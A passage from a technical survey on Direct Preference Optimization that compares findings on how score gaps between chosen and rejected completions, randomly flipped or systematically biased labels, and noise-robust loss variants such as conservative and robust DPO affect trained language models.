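*Finding the Sweet Spot* fills in the range between a coin toss and the widest possible gap. For each prompt, the study sampled 200 completions from the policy and scored them with a reward model. It calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores and picked seven completions: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side. Each of the 21 possible pairings became its own dataset, and DPO on four starting models gave 84 policies. (Two came from versions of Llama-3-8B and two from versions of Mistral-7B.)

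The experiments used AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of another model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began with a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for long answers, of 23.75%. Training on pairs in which the chosen completion scored two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected completion scored one above raised the rate to 34.63%. With the same level for the chosen completion and a rejected completion two standard deviations below the mean, the rate reached 48.18%. This pairing was usually the best across the four models. None of the 84 policies did worse than its starting model.

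A repeat with 400 samples per prompt varied the rejected completion while holding the chosen one fixed. These are the win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Rejected completion | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 standard deviations above mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above mean | 28.4% | not applicable |
| 1 standard deviation above mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 standard deviation below mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
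| 2 standard deviations below mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |

In the first column, the win rate rises by 20 points as the rejected completion's score falls from two standard deviations above the mean to the mean, then barely changes as the score falls another two standard deviations. Widening the gap therefore helps much more when it is narrow than when it is already wide.

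Narrow pairs could do badly because more of their labels are wrong or because even a correct label teaches less. The model from the previous section, in which a score is true quality plus an independent error, gives an idea of the first effect. It implies the following shares of correct labels:

| Score gap, in standard deviations | Errors have a third of the variance of true quality | Errors have the same variance as true quality |
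|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 89% | 76% |
| 2 | 99% | 92% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

At a gap of one standard deviation, most labels would be right even with a poor reward model, so wrong labels alone seem unlikely to explain the weak results from narrow pairs. The small difference in quality between the two responses probably matters too. The experiment changed both factors at once, so it can't separate their effects.

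### When the lowest score is a bad choice

Using the lowest-scoring completion as the rejected one, instead of a completion scoring two standard deviations below the mean, widened the gap but lowered the win rate by 7 to 11 points. Pairing the highest-scoring completion with the lowest gave a win rate of 45.2% from 5 samples and 46.9% from 20, but only 43.0% from 60 and 42.0% from 400. Training loss kept falling as the policy got better at separating the pairs, but its answers did not improve.

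*Finding the Sweet Spot* offers a mathematical explanation. Among $n$ normally distributed scores, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is roughly

$$2\sigma_r\sqrt{2\log n}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The study puts this gap into the DPO loss and concludes that as $n$ grows, the loss saturates and the learning signal fades. But the DPO loss contains the policy's own margin, not the reward model's scores, so the argument works only if texts with a wide score gap are also easy for the policy to tell apart.

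The worst of 400 completions may be cut off, stuck in a loop or written in the wrong language. A policy trained on a pair containing such a completion can lower the loss by avoiding an obvious defect that it produces once in several hundred attempts, and learn little about what separates a good answer from an ordinary one. The lowest score is also more likely than the others to be a scoring error. Both explanations are guesses, since the study reports only the scores and results and doesn't describe the texts.

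None of this should worry a developer who samples four or five completions, because the lowest of five normally distributed scores averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. *Finding the Sweet Spot* recommends rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random samples and choosing the highest-scoring of all the samples. The study calls the lowest of five a proxy for two standard deviations below the mean. On average it is nearer to one, but the table shows little difference between completions at one and two standard deviations below.

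With 400 samples, the recipe reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest-scoring one. The gain over simpler practice is smaller, because Meng and colleagues had already reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model using the best and worst of five samples.

### The gap against the quality of the chosen completion

When the gap is wider, the chosen completion is often better too, which makes it hard to tell which of the two improves the policy. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO can use the gap to improve a policy even when neither completion is better than the policy's own writing, as long as one is better than the other in a useful way.

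The simplest experiment measured the number of bold section headings per response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote 5.9. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs where the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the count to 1.1, while pairs with three headings in both responses left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

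The policy thus extended the difference between the paired responses far beyond anything in the data. This is encouraging when the difference is one of quality, but worrying because training could also amplify a labeller's habits. One extra heading might hardly change a general quality score, yet headings took over the model's writing because the chosen response had the extra heading in every pair. The bias towards exclamation marks imagined earlier could grow in the same way.

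For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training, on responses from seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of models, always marking the larger model's response as preferred. GPT-4o graded 10,000 responses per model from 1 to 5, and the gap for each dataset was the difference between its two models' average grades. Average performance on 11 benchmarks rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

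That threshold describes whole datasets, and individual pairs could have much smaller or even negative gaps. In one dataset, the labels favoured the 3-billion-parameter model's responses over the 1.5-billion-parameter model's, and GPT-4o's choice matched the label on 80.5% of pairs. Training on this dataset raised the benchmark average from 57.2 to 63.4. Geng and colleagues also relabelled the same pairs with GPT-4o, a much stronger judge, which changed about a fifth of the labels. Training on the relabelled pairs gave an average of 62.9, so the new labels brought no overall gain.

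The 63.4 also slightly exceeds the 63.0 from Tülu 3's original preference data, even though GPT-4o had graded the chosen responses in that data much higher, at 4.44 against 3.98. Geng and colleagues found that the chosen responses had to come from a model roughly as capable as the policy, and that responses better than that added little. Chosen responses from the much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model still helped, but less than the gap would predict.

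Two datasets made the policy worse than it was before training. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected responses from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that the policy was learning to avoid good writing, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own. *Finding the Sweet Spot* found no such harm, perhaps because all its completions came from the policy itself.

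Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a far simpler model than a language model. A student classifier learns to prefer one teacher's answers to a weaker teacher's. If $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the two teachers' weights, scaled to length 1, the average update points along

$$\theta_c - \theta_r$$

Wherever the teachers give the same answer, right or wrong, the update is zero. The better teacher's weights are closer to the true weights, so the difference between the two teachers' weights points partly in the right direction, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of the difference is error, but in high dimensions it is usually almost at right angles to the student's errors, so it does limited harm if training stops in time. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough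 for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help. The result relies on drawing the teachers' errors at random, so it doesn't cover a labeller with a consistent bias.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the same Tülu model and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used a Skywork reward model to rank five responses to each prompt. With the best response always chosen, changing the rejected one from the second best to the worst raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.6% to 36.5%. With the worst always rejected, changing the chosen one from the second worst to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The second change also widens the gap, so that comparison alone can't separate the effect of a better chosen response from the effect of a wider gap.

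A further experiment controlled the average chosen score and the average gap more closely:

| Average score of chosen response | Average gap | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

The first two rows have identical chosen responses, as do the next two. In these comparisons, a much wider gap adds only 1.4 and 0.8 points, respectively. Better chosen responses add 8.7 points at almost the same gap, as the first and fifth rows show. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points from a wider gap with "constant" chosen quality, but there the average chosen score rises along with the gap. The rows with identical chosen responses are the fair test of the gap, and their small gains suggest that chosen quality matters more.

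Pan and colleagues support this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen completions for a prompt and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones, and assume that each pair draws from them independently. Then the best policy satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

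DPO raises the probability of texts that appear more often as chosen than as rejected. Making bad rejected texts worse changes the ratio of the chosen distribution $\pi_w$ to the rejected distribution mainly where $\pi_w$ is already tiny, so it need not affect the good texts much. If the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and DPO doesn't change the policy.

The formula explains why returns from a wider gap diminish, but it doesn't show that the chosen texts set an upper limit. It is symmetric in $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ and applies to each text separately. A language model generalises from one text to another, and a model that writes 81 headings after training on texts with at most three has gone well beyond its chosen examples. Pan and colleagues call it "intuitively unreasonable" to expect responses much better than the chosen ones, and Geng and colleagues tested this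 intuition.

They also show when the rejected text should matter least. If the policy generates the rejected completions itself as training goes on, the average gradient of their log-probability is zero, because the probabilities of all possible texts must sum to one. At a small $\beta$, nearly every pair has a weight close to 1/2, so the rejected completions contribute almost nothing to the average gradient, and DPO resembles supervised fine-tuning on the chosen completions. In the experiment, the two methods reached 37.6% and 35.8% on one dataset, and 19.0% and 18.7% on another.

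### Where the two findings conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears if the gap matters only up to a threshold. Pan and colleagues' narrowest average gap, 1.34 reward points, may already be past it. The 400-sample table above fits this pattern, with large gains from widening a narrow gap and small gains after that. Pan and colleagues also cite a 2024 comparison by Khaki and colleagues, who got similar results whether the rejected answer was the worst of several or a random one.

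Pan and colleagues' figures suggest that better chosen completions keep helping once they match the policy's own level, at least on AlpacaEval 2, but the 400-sample results point the other way. If rewards are normally distributed, the highest of 400 completions lies about three standard deviations above the mean, so each entry in the first column of that table has about the same gap as the entry one row lower in the second column. At a gap of one standard deviation, the higher-scoring chosen completions gave 28.4% and the lower-scoring ones 35.2%. At two, the figures were 42.3% and 46.8%, and at three they were almost equal. Raising the chosen score without widening the gap never helped. All these chosen completions were well above the policy's average, though, so the results are consistent with a benefit that levels off and don't show that quality is unimportant at lower scores.

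The studies also measure success differently. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, many of them tests of knowledge or mathematics, while most of Pan and colleagues' effect appears on AlpacaEval 2. Even on AlpacaEval 2, Tülu scored 36.1% with the pairs from Qwen's 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter models, about the same as the 36.5% from Pan and colleagues' best pairs. The weaker data used about 271,000 prompts and the stronger data about 42,000, so the larger number of prompts may have made up for the lower quality.

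The two findings differ little in practice for someone labelling with a classifier. Both favour pairs in which the chosen completion is at least as good as the policy's usual output and the rejected one is clearly worse. The evidence for widening the gap beyond that is weak. Where the completions come from can matter more than a wider gap. In Pan and colleagues' work, mixing in 10% of pairs with rejected responses from the policy itself raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%.

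### What developers do with near ties

Published recipes mostly avoid near ties. Chen and colleagues quote the Llama 3 developers, who trained on pairs whose chosen response people had marked as better or significantly better, and discarded pairs of similar responses. The Qwen2 developers sampled several responses from the policy and used a reward model to pick the most and least preferred. Tülu 3, as Geng and colleagues describe it, used GPT-4o to score responses from several strong models, at a cost of about $10,000, then paired the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one.

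Some recipes choose pairs without using a score gap. *Holistic Capability Preservation* (2025), a report on a compact reasoning model, describes 20,000 DPO pairs whose rejected responses were selected by rules, such as preferring longer outputs. The developers wanted to reduce repetition, which this rule targeted directly. They also added 3,000 human-curated pairs to fix problems such as missing formatting tags. Rejecting longer outputs makes length a systematic difference between chosen and rejected responses, which is sensible only if the aim is shorter answers.

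Two 2026 recipes described earlier, for LLM-jp-4 and the text-recognition system DharmaOCR, require a minimum gap between the two scores and a minimum value for the higher one. This combination fits the experimental evidence well because it guards against both narrow gaps and poor chosen completions. With four or five samples per prompt, either recipe is also unlikely to pick an exceptionally bad rejected text.

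A fixed minimum gap removes every pair from prompts whose completions all score alike, such as questions that the policy always answers well or always gets wrong. The experiments above didn't test the effect of this. In Chen and colleagues' translation data, every sentence still supplied a clear pair after ties were removed, and *Finding the Sweet Spot* measured gaps relative to each prompt's own spread, so even prompts with little variation supplied pairs. A developer who uses a fixed threshold should count how many prompts still have pairs and check which kinds have none, because the policy will get no direct training on those.

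## Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Preference datasets with different noise rates usually also differ in subject, size and the source of their completions. To isolate the effect of noise, researchers start with labels they treat as correct, flip a chosen fraction of them, and train a separate policy for each fraction they test.

Gao and colleagues, whose table of published noise rates appeared earlier, ran an experiment of this kind on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in Anthropic's dialogues. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. The policy was T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, it wrote eight completions for each prompt, and they grouped these completions at random into four pairs.

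They then labelled the pairs with three simulated labellers, each of which could reach any noise rate:

| Labeller | How it errs | Setting for 20% noise on summaries | Setting for 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reverses every label with the same probability | 20% | 40% |
| Stochastic | Picks the better completion with probability $\sigma(\Delta r/\gamma)$, so it errs most on close pairs | $\gamma$ = 0.9 | $\gamma$ = 3.9 |
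| Gaussian | Adds a separate random error, with standard deviation $\delta$, to each score before comparing them | $\delta$ = 1.55 | $\delta$ = 6.5 |

Here $\Delta r$ is the true difference in reward. Gao and colleagues trained the policies with $\beta$ at 0.5 and repeated each run 5 to 10 times with different random seeds. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the large reward model scored the trained policy's completion higher than one from the fine-tuned starting model, so 50% means no improvement.

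The same reward model defined the correct labels and graded the results, so at a noise rate of zero, no label was wrong by the standard used for grading. The reward model's disagreements with people therefore add no extra label noise to the curve, but the curve doesn't measure how readers would have judged the policies.

### The cost of each extra error

More noise lowered the win rate with every labeller and on both tasks. Below a noise rate of 0.3, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 0.4 the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a noise rate of 0.45, where the win rate stayed above 50%. At 0.5, where the labels are random, the win rate fell below 50%.

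This shape resembles the curve in Im and Li's theory, where the share of wrongly ordered pairs stays low over a wide range of noise and then rises roughly linearly to one half. The choice of metric probably exaggerates the bend, because the same loss of quality reduces a win rate near 50% more than it reduces a high one. If scores are normally distributed and training raises their average by two standard deviations, the trained policy wins 92% of comparisons with its starting model. Losing half a standard deviation then lowers the win rate by about 7 points. For a policy that is only half a standard deviation better than its starting model, the same loss lowers the win rate by 14 points.

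The result at 0.5 also needs explaining, because the ideal margin under random labels is 0, which would leave the policy unchanged. A real run has a finite number of pairs and can fit accidental patterns in them, and most arbitrary changes to a fine-tuned model probably make it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three labellers at the same noise rate, and concluded that the rate of noise matters and the type doesn't. Mistakes on close pairs may still do less harm than mistakes on clear ones, but the experiment had little chance of showing this, because the labellers differed most at noise rates where the curve is flat. At 20% noise on summaries, the stochastic labeller is right about 56% of the time on a gap of 0.2 and 97% of the time on a gap of 3, whereas the random labeller is right 80% of the time on both. At 40% noise, where the curve is steep, the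 stochastic labeller's figures are 51% and 68%, much closer to the random labeller's 60%. At 50% noise, all three labellers choose at random.

The larger limitation is that none of the three labellers makes mistakes that depend on the text. Gao and colleagues intended the Gaussian labeller to imitate a flawed reward model, but it draws a fresh error for every completion, whereas a reward model that overrates long answers does so consistently. The conclusion therefore covers only three kinds of error, all unrelated to length, dialect or style, and the experiments with biased labellers described below contradict it as a general rule.

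### Regularisation and filtering

Gao and colleagues tried to limit the damage from wrong labels by raising $\beta$, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model. This generally failed to help and in some cases lowered the win rate, including with random and stochastic noise on summaries. Raising the dropout rate, the share of the network's internal signals that training switches off at random to discourage memorisation, made the results significantly worse. Both methods weaken what the policy learns from correct labels as well as from wrong ones.

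Filtering out pairs with small score gaps worked better. Gao and colleagues converted each pair's true score gap into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and trained only on pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39, removed over half of the pairs. Although they didn't replace the removed pairs, the win rate improved consistently with stochastic and Gaussian noise. A threshold of 0.99 left too few pairs and lowered performance at every noise rate.

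With random noise, filtering didn't help at all, because flips were as common among the remaining pairs as among the discarded ones. (This implies that the filter used only the size of the gap. If it had also checked which completion scored higher, it would have caught every flip.)

The filter relied on the large reward model's true scores, and a developer who had those could correct the labels instead. In practice, developers have only the gap between the labeller's own scores. That gap is good enough to find wrong labels when the labeller's errors are Gaussian. If the true gaps are normally distributed around zero, as random pairing roughly ensures, keeping the half of the pairs with the widest measured gaps leaves the same noise rate as keeping the half with the widest true gaps. In both cases, a noise rate of 20% falls to about 7%. The pairs chosen by measured gap have narrower true gaps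 on average, so the policy may learn somewhat less from them.

### Flipped toxicity labels

In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) flipped labels in a toxicity dataset and found that noise was harmful from the start. They trained GPT-2 Medium on 500 of the pairs that Lee and colleagues had generated by steering a model towards toxic text, then used Detoxify to score the model's toxicity on prompts that tend to provoke it. The score before training was 48.0%, averaged over three runs.

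| Labels flipped | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the clean-label reduction that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 42.1% | 57% |
| 20% | 44.6% | 33% |
| 30% | 45.8% | 21% |
| 40% | 48.0% | none |
| 50% | 51.4% | none; more toxic than before training |

Flipping 10% of the labels removed over two-fifths of the benefit, and flipping 40% removed all of it. The standard deviations across runs were about one point or less, so chance is unlikely to explain the trend. The policy's perplexity stayed between 29.6 and 30.0, so the flips made it more toxic without making it noticeably less fluent.

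Uppaal and colleagues also varied the number of correctly labelled pairs, which allows a rough estimate of how many noisy pairs match a given number of clean ones. With 100 clean pairs, toxicity fell only to 46.1%, about the same as with 500 pairs of which 30% were flipped, even though the noisy set contained 350 correct labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound gives a similar ratio. At a noise rate of 0.3, it requires 6.25 times as many pairs, which makes 500 noisy pairs equivalent to 80 clean ones. The match is partly luck, since results with 100 pairs varied by several points between runs and the bound applies to a corrected loss.

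*DenseDPO* (2025) reports a similar result for video generators. Randomly flipping 20% or 40% of the labels lowered every metric, and training on half the labels gave clearly better results than training on all of them with 40% flipped.

The flips destroyed only part of the information in Uppaal and colleagues' pairs. Their own method, ProFS, looks for the directions along which a model's internal representations of toxic and non-toxic texts differ, then removes those directions from the model's weights. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of the difference but doesn't change its axis. With half the labels flipped, ProFS still reduced toxicity to 28.2%, compared with 26.8% on clean labels. DPO also needs the labels to determine which way to move along the axis, and the flips removed that information.

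### Policies with seven billion parameters

In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) come closest to repeating the random-noise experiment on larger models. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in three datasets and trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B with plain DPO, among other methods. For the two chat datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, GPT-4 judged the trained models' responses against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. For the summarisation dataset, it judged their summaries against the preferred ones in the dataset.

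| Policy and dataset | Win rate, no flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% | 7.9 points |
| Mistral, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 4.0 points |
| Mistral, Reddit summaries | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% | 13.4 points |
| Llama-2, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 points |
| Llama-2, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% | 6.3 points |
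| Llama-2, Reddit summaries | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% | 21.6 points |

The scores in every row fall, with total losses ranging from 4 to almost 22 points for the same flips. Liang and colleagues took the 90.6% starting value for Mistral on UltraFeedback from the published result of another model, Zephyr, so part of that row's first drop may come from differences in training. The two policies are about the same size, and neither was consistently more robust.

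In the same experiment, win rates fell when training made repeated passes over noisy data. With clean labels on the summaries, Llama-2's win rate rose from 49.0% after one pass to 53.6% after two. With 20% of labels flipped, it fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three, and Mistral's fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. Meanwhile, the gap between Llama-2's DPO losses on flipped and unflipped pairs narrowed, which suggests that the policy was memorising individual wrong labels in the later passes. A single pass over the data is an easy precaution for a developer who suspects noise.

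Two years later, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) reported a similar experiment in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. They used GPT-5.1 as the judge, but the policy was again Llama-2-7B. They compared every other method with plain DPO at the same noise rate, so their results rank the methods but don't show how much plain DPO's performance dropped because of the noise. Neither this experiment nor Liang and colleagues' shows whether a policy with many more than 7 billion parameters is less affected by wrong labels or memorises them more readily.

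### Why measured sensitivity differs

Between 0 and 40% flipped labels, Liang and colleagues' policies lost an average of 1 to 5 points of win rate for each additional 10 percentage points of flips. Uppaal and colleagues' policy lost almost half its benefit with the first 10 points. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in several ways that affect how quickly performance falls as more labels are flipped.

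One is the noise already in the data. Gao and colleagues began at zero by construction, whereas Liang and colleagues flipped labels that already contained mistakes. If a share $n$ of the original labels is wrong and a share $f$ of all labels then flips at random, the total noise rate is

$$n + f - 2nf$$

With a quarter of the original labels wrong, flipping 20% of all labels raises the noise rate to 35%, and flipping 40% raises it to 45%. An experiment that reports 40% noise on human-labelled summaries may therefore fall on the steepest part of Gao and colleagues' curve. Uppaal and colleagues' clean condition wasn't entirely clean either. They note that some rejected texts aren't fully toxic, and one of their printed examples is a harmless passage about netball.

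The amount of data matters because random errors cancel only across many pairs. Gao and colleagues had tens of thousands of prompts with four pairs each, while Uppaal and colleagues had 500 pairs in total. Sampling more responses per prompt also adds labels for that prompt, which helps if their errors are independent.

Win rates depend on the opponent. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a 50% win rate means the policy is no better than it was before training. In one of Liang and colleagues' tasks, it means the policy's summaries are as good as the dataset's preferred ones. A policy that beats an old model 90% of the time can lose a good deal of quality before its win rate falls much. Noise can also lower the win rate without lowering other metrics. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), noise lowered the win rate of one DPO variant but slightly raised its accuracy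 at ranking held-out pairs. The study suggests that the noise kept the variant from overfitting to weak preferences. A developer who checked only ranking accuracy would have concluded that the noise was harmless.

The task also matters, though its effect is hard to isolate. Liang and colleagues suggest that summaries are more sensitive because judging them is more objective than judging chat. Im and Li's theory suggests the opposite, since it predicts the least sensitivity where the data form tight, well-separated groups, and they recommend examining that structure before training on noisy labels. The different opponents and the unknown noise in the original labels could also explain why noise did the most harm on summaries. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that plain DPO fell from 55% to 45% at the lower of two noise settings on a less familiar task, writing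 reward functions for a health-worker programme.

A developer therefore can't use published results to predict how quickly performance will fall as label errors increase. A small trial that flips a further 10% of the project's own labels at random, retrains, and measures the drop in performance would give a better estimate. A large drop means that random errors already in the data are probably lowering performance too. The trial doesn't measure the effect of errors that depend on the text.

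### Labellers with a consistent bias

Automatic labellers do make errors of that kind. *DeDPO* (2026), which studied image generators, used a vision-language model whose labels agreed with people's 80% of the time. It examined the prompts on which they disagreed and found identifiable patterns in the disagreements. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that wrong human labels also depend on the content of the pair and on how its two responses relate.

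Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured what a policy learns from such a labeller. They took prompts and responses from UltraFeedback and ended each response with a signature. The first name signalled a gender and a race, and had nothing to do with the quality of the answer. Sixty simulated annotators then voted, four on each pair. Each annotator followed the Bradley-Terry model with a personal bonus for the favoured kind of name:

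$$p_k(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2) + \theta_k(\delta_1 - \delta_2)\big)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is annotator $k$'s bias, and $\delta$ is 1 for a response with the favoured signature and 0 for one without it. The biases averaged about 1.0 in log-odds, so an average annotator choosing between two equally good responses would pick the one with the favoured signature 73% of the time.

The policy began by using both kinds of signature equally often. After plain DPO, it used the favoured one with a probability of 0.96. Ferrara and colleagues report that DPO learned the bias in every setting they tested, including models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The type of error matters more than the rate here, because random flips carry no information about names and could not have produced this bias however often they occurred. With random flips, the ideal policy would have kept the signatures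 balanced.

The policy also became more biased than its labellers, and the mathematics of DPO explains why. If the policy absorbs a shared bias of $c$ into its reward, its odds of writing a response with the favoured attribute, rather than the same response without it, rise by a factor of

$$e^{c/\beta}$$

For a bias of 1.0, the factor is about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A probability of 0.96 corresponds to a factor of 24. A real run may not reach the ideal value, but a small $\beta$ makes the policy almost always follow a moderate bias in the labeller.

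Ferrara and colleagues also prove that the votes alone can't reveal a shared bias. Suppose every annotator favours answers with headings. Headings may make answers better, or the annotators may all share an irrelevant taste for them, and the votes would be the same either way. Comparing annotators shows only how much their biases differ. A developer with one classifier can't make even that comparison, so they need outside evidence, such as a second labeller with different flaws or a set of careful human judgements.

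Their experiment with real people has the same ambiguity. With ties removed, MultiPref contains 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators. Plain DPO made the policy's answers longer, and a correction for length bias removed about half the increase without lowering their judged quality. This suggests that some of the extra length was useless, but the labels don't show how much longer the answers should have been.

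Earlier experiments with structured noise give weaker evidence. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on data in which 30% or 50% of the pairs favoured a much longer answer. With plain DPO, 56.6% of the policy's answers were longer than the fine-tuned model's when trained on the 30% data, and 60.5% were longer when trained on the 50% data. With 150 prompts, that difference could be due to chance. The 30% and 50% also aren't noise rates, since a longer answer can be the better one.

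In a second experiment, Afzali and colleagues reversed labels on pairs where one response was much more harmful than the other. As the share of reversed pairs rose from 5% to 10% and then 15%, the policy's harmfulness score rose from 3.51 to 3.64 and then 3.67. They report no run without reversals, so it isn't clear whether the first 5% caused most of the increase in harmfulness.

The filter that worked for Gao and colleagues can make a consistent bias worse. For illustration, suppose that exactly one completion in each pair has some irrelevant attribute, and that true differences in quality are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The completion with the attribute should then win half the time. A classifier that adds 1 to the score of every completion with the attribute makes it win 84% of the time and gets 34% of the labels wrong. Keeping only pairs whose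 classifier scores differ by at least 1 removes every wrong label, because the bias can reverse a pair only when the resulting gap is below 1. But the completion with the attribute wins 96% of the remaining pairs, so the attribute predicts the label better than it did before filtering.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar problem in datasets that always pair the same two language models, even if the stronger model's answer is better every time. The study proposes that a more suitable standard than the noise rate is that no irrelevant feature should help to predict which completion won. Such a feature may appear in the texts as long as it is equally common in winning and losing completions. A developer can check this without trusted labels by counting how often the longer completion wins, or the one with headings, or the one in a particular dialect.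 The count should cover each type of prompt separately, because the study also shows that the bias can be stronger within particular domains than across the dataset on average.

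## Comparisons of losses designed for poor labels

A developer who can't get better labels can still change the loss. Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO meant to limit the damage from poor labels. Some use information that plain DPO ignores, such as an estimate of the noise rate or the labeller's scores. Others use the policy's margin on each pair, as plain DPO does, but treat a low margin as a possible sign that the label is wrong. All of them depend on an assumption about how labels go wrong.

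### Correcting for a known noise rate

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, described in a 2023 note, assumes that every label is wrong with the same probability $\varepsilon$. Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the plain DPO loss on a pair with margin $m$, so that $\ell(-m)$ is the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO blends the two:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

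This is the soft-label loss given earlier, with the same soft label, $q = 1-\varepsilon$, on every pair.

Robust DPO, the corrected loss behind Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee, starts from the same assumption but subtracts the reversed loss and then rescales:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The subtraction removes the average effect of the flips. Suppose the noise rate is 0.2 and the policy has a margin of 2 in favour of the truly better completion. The robust loss is then −0.540 if the label is correct and 2.794 if it is flipped. With four correct labels for every flipped one, the average is 0.127, which is the plain DPO loss on a correct label. The same cancellation happens at every margin if $\varepsilon$ matches the true noise rate.

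The table compares the losses at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The weight is how strongly a pair raises its own margin, and a negative weight means the pair lowers it.

| Loss | Loss at margin 2 | Weight at margin 0 | Weight at margin 2 | Weight at margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.127 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.527 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.19 |
| Robust DPO | −0.540 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

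At a noise rate of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the conservative DPO weight, $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, reaches zero at a margin of 1.39, and beyond that point the loss reduces the margin. The robust DPO weight, $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, never falls below a third at the same noise rate, so the loss keeps increasing the margin however large it becomes. The two corrections therefore change plain DPO's weight, $\sigma(-m)$, in opposite directions, although they share an assumption about the labels.

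Whether conservative or robust DPO helps depends on whether the policy generalises or memorises. Suppose the policy responds only to features that many pairs share, and a fifth of the labels are flipped at random. Plain DPO then settles at a margin of 1.39, as shown earlier. Conservative DPO treats each label as if it had a further 20% chance of being flipped. The average soft label in favour of the better completion is therefore $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, and the margin settles at 0.75. Robust DPO cancels the effect of the flips and, like plain DPO on clean labels, has no finite ideal margin.

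If the policy memorises individual pairs, conservative DPO limits the harm from wrong labels, because it stops increasing the margin on each one at 1.39. Robust DPO pushes the policy towards each wrong label harder than plain DPO does.

Both formulas use the same $\varepsilon$ for every pair, regardless of its text. If a classifier misclassifies every sarcastic review, both losses will still train the policy to prefer the wrong review in those pairs, even if the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to the correct overall noise rate.

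### Using the labeller's scores

A single noise rate treats a pair that the classifier scored at 0.98 and 0.95 like one that it scored at 0.98 and 0.05. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use the difference. Their loss subtracts an offset $\Delta$ from the margin:

$$-\log\sigma(m - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\log(s_w - s_l)$$

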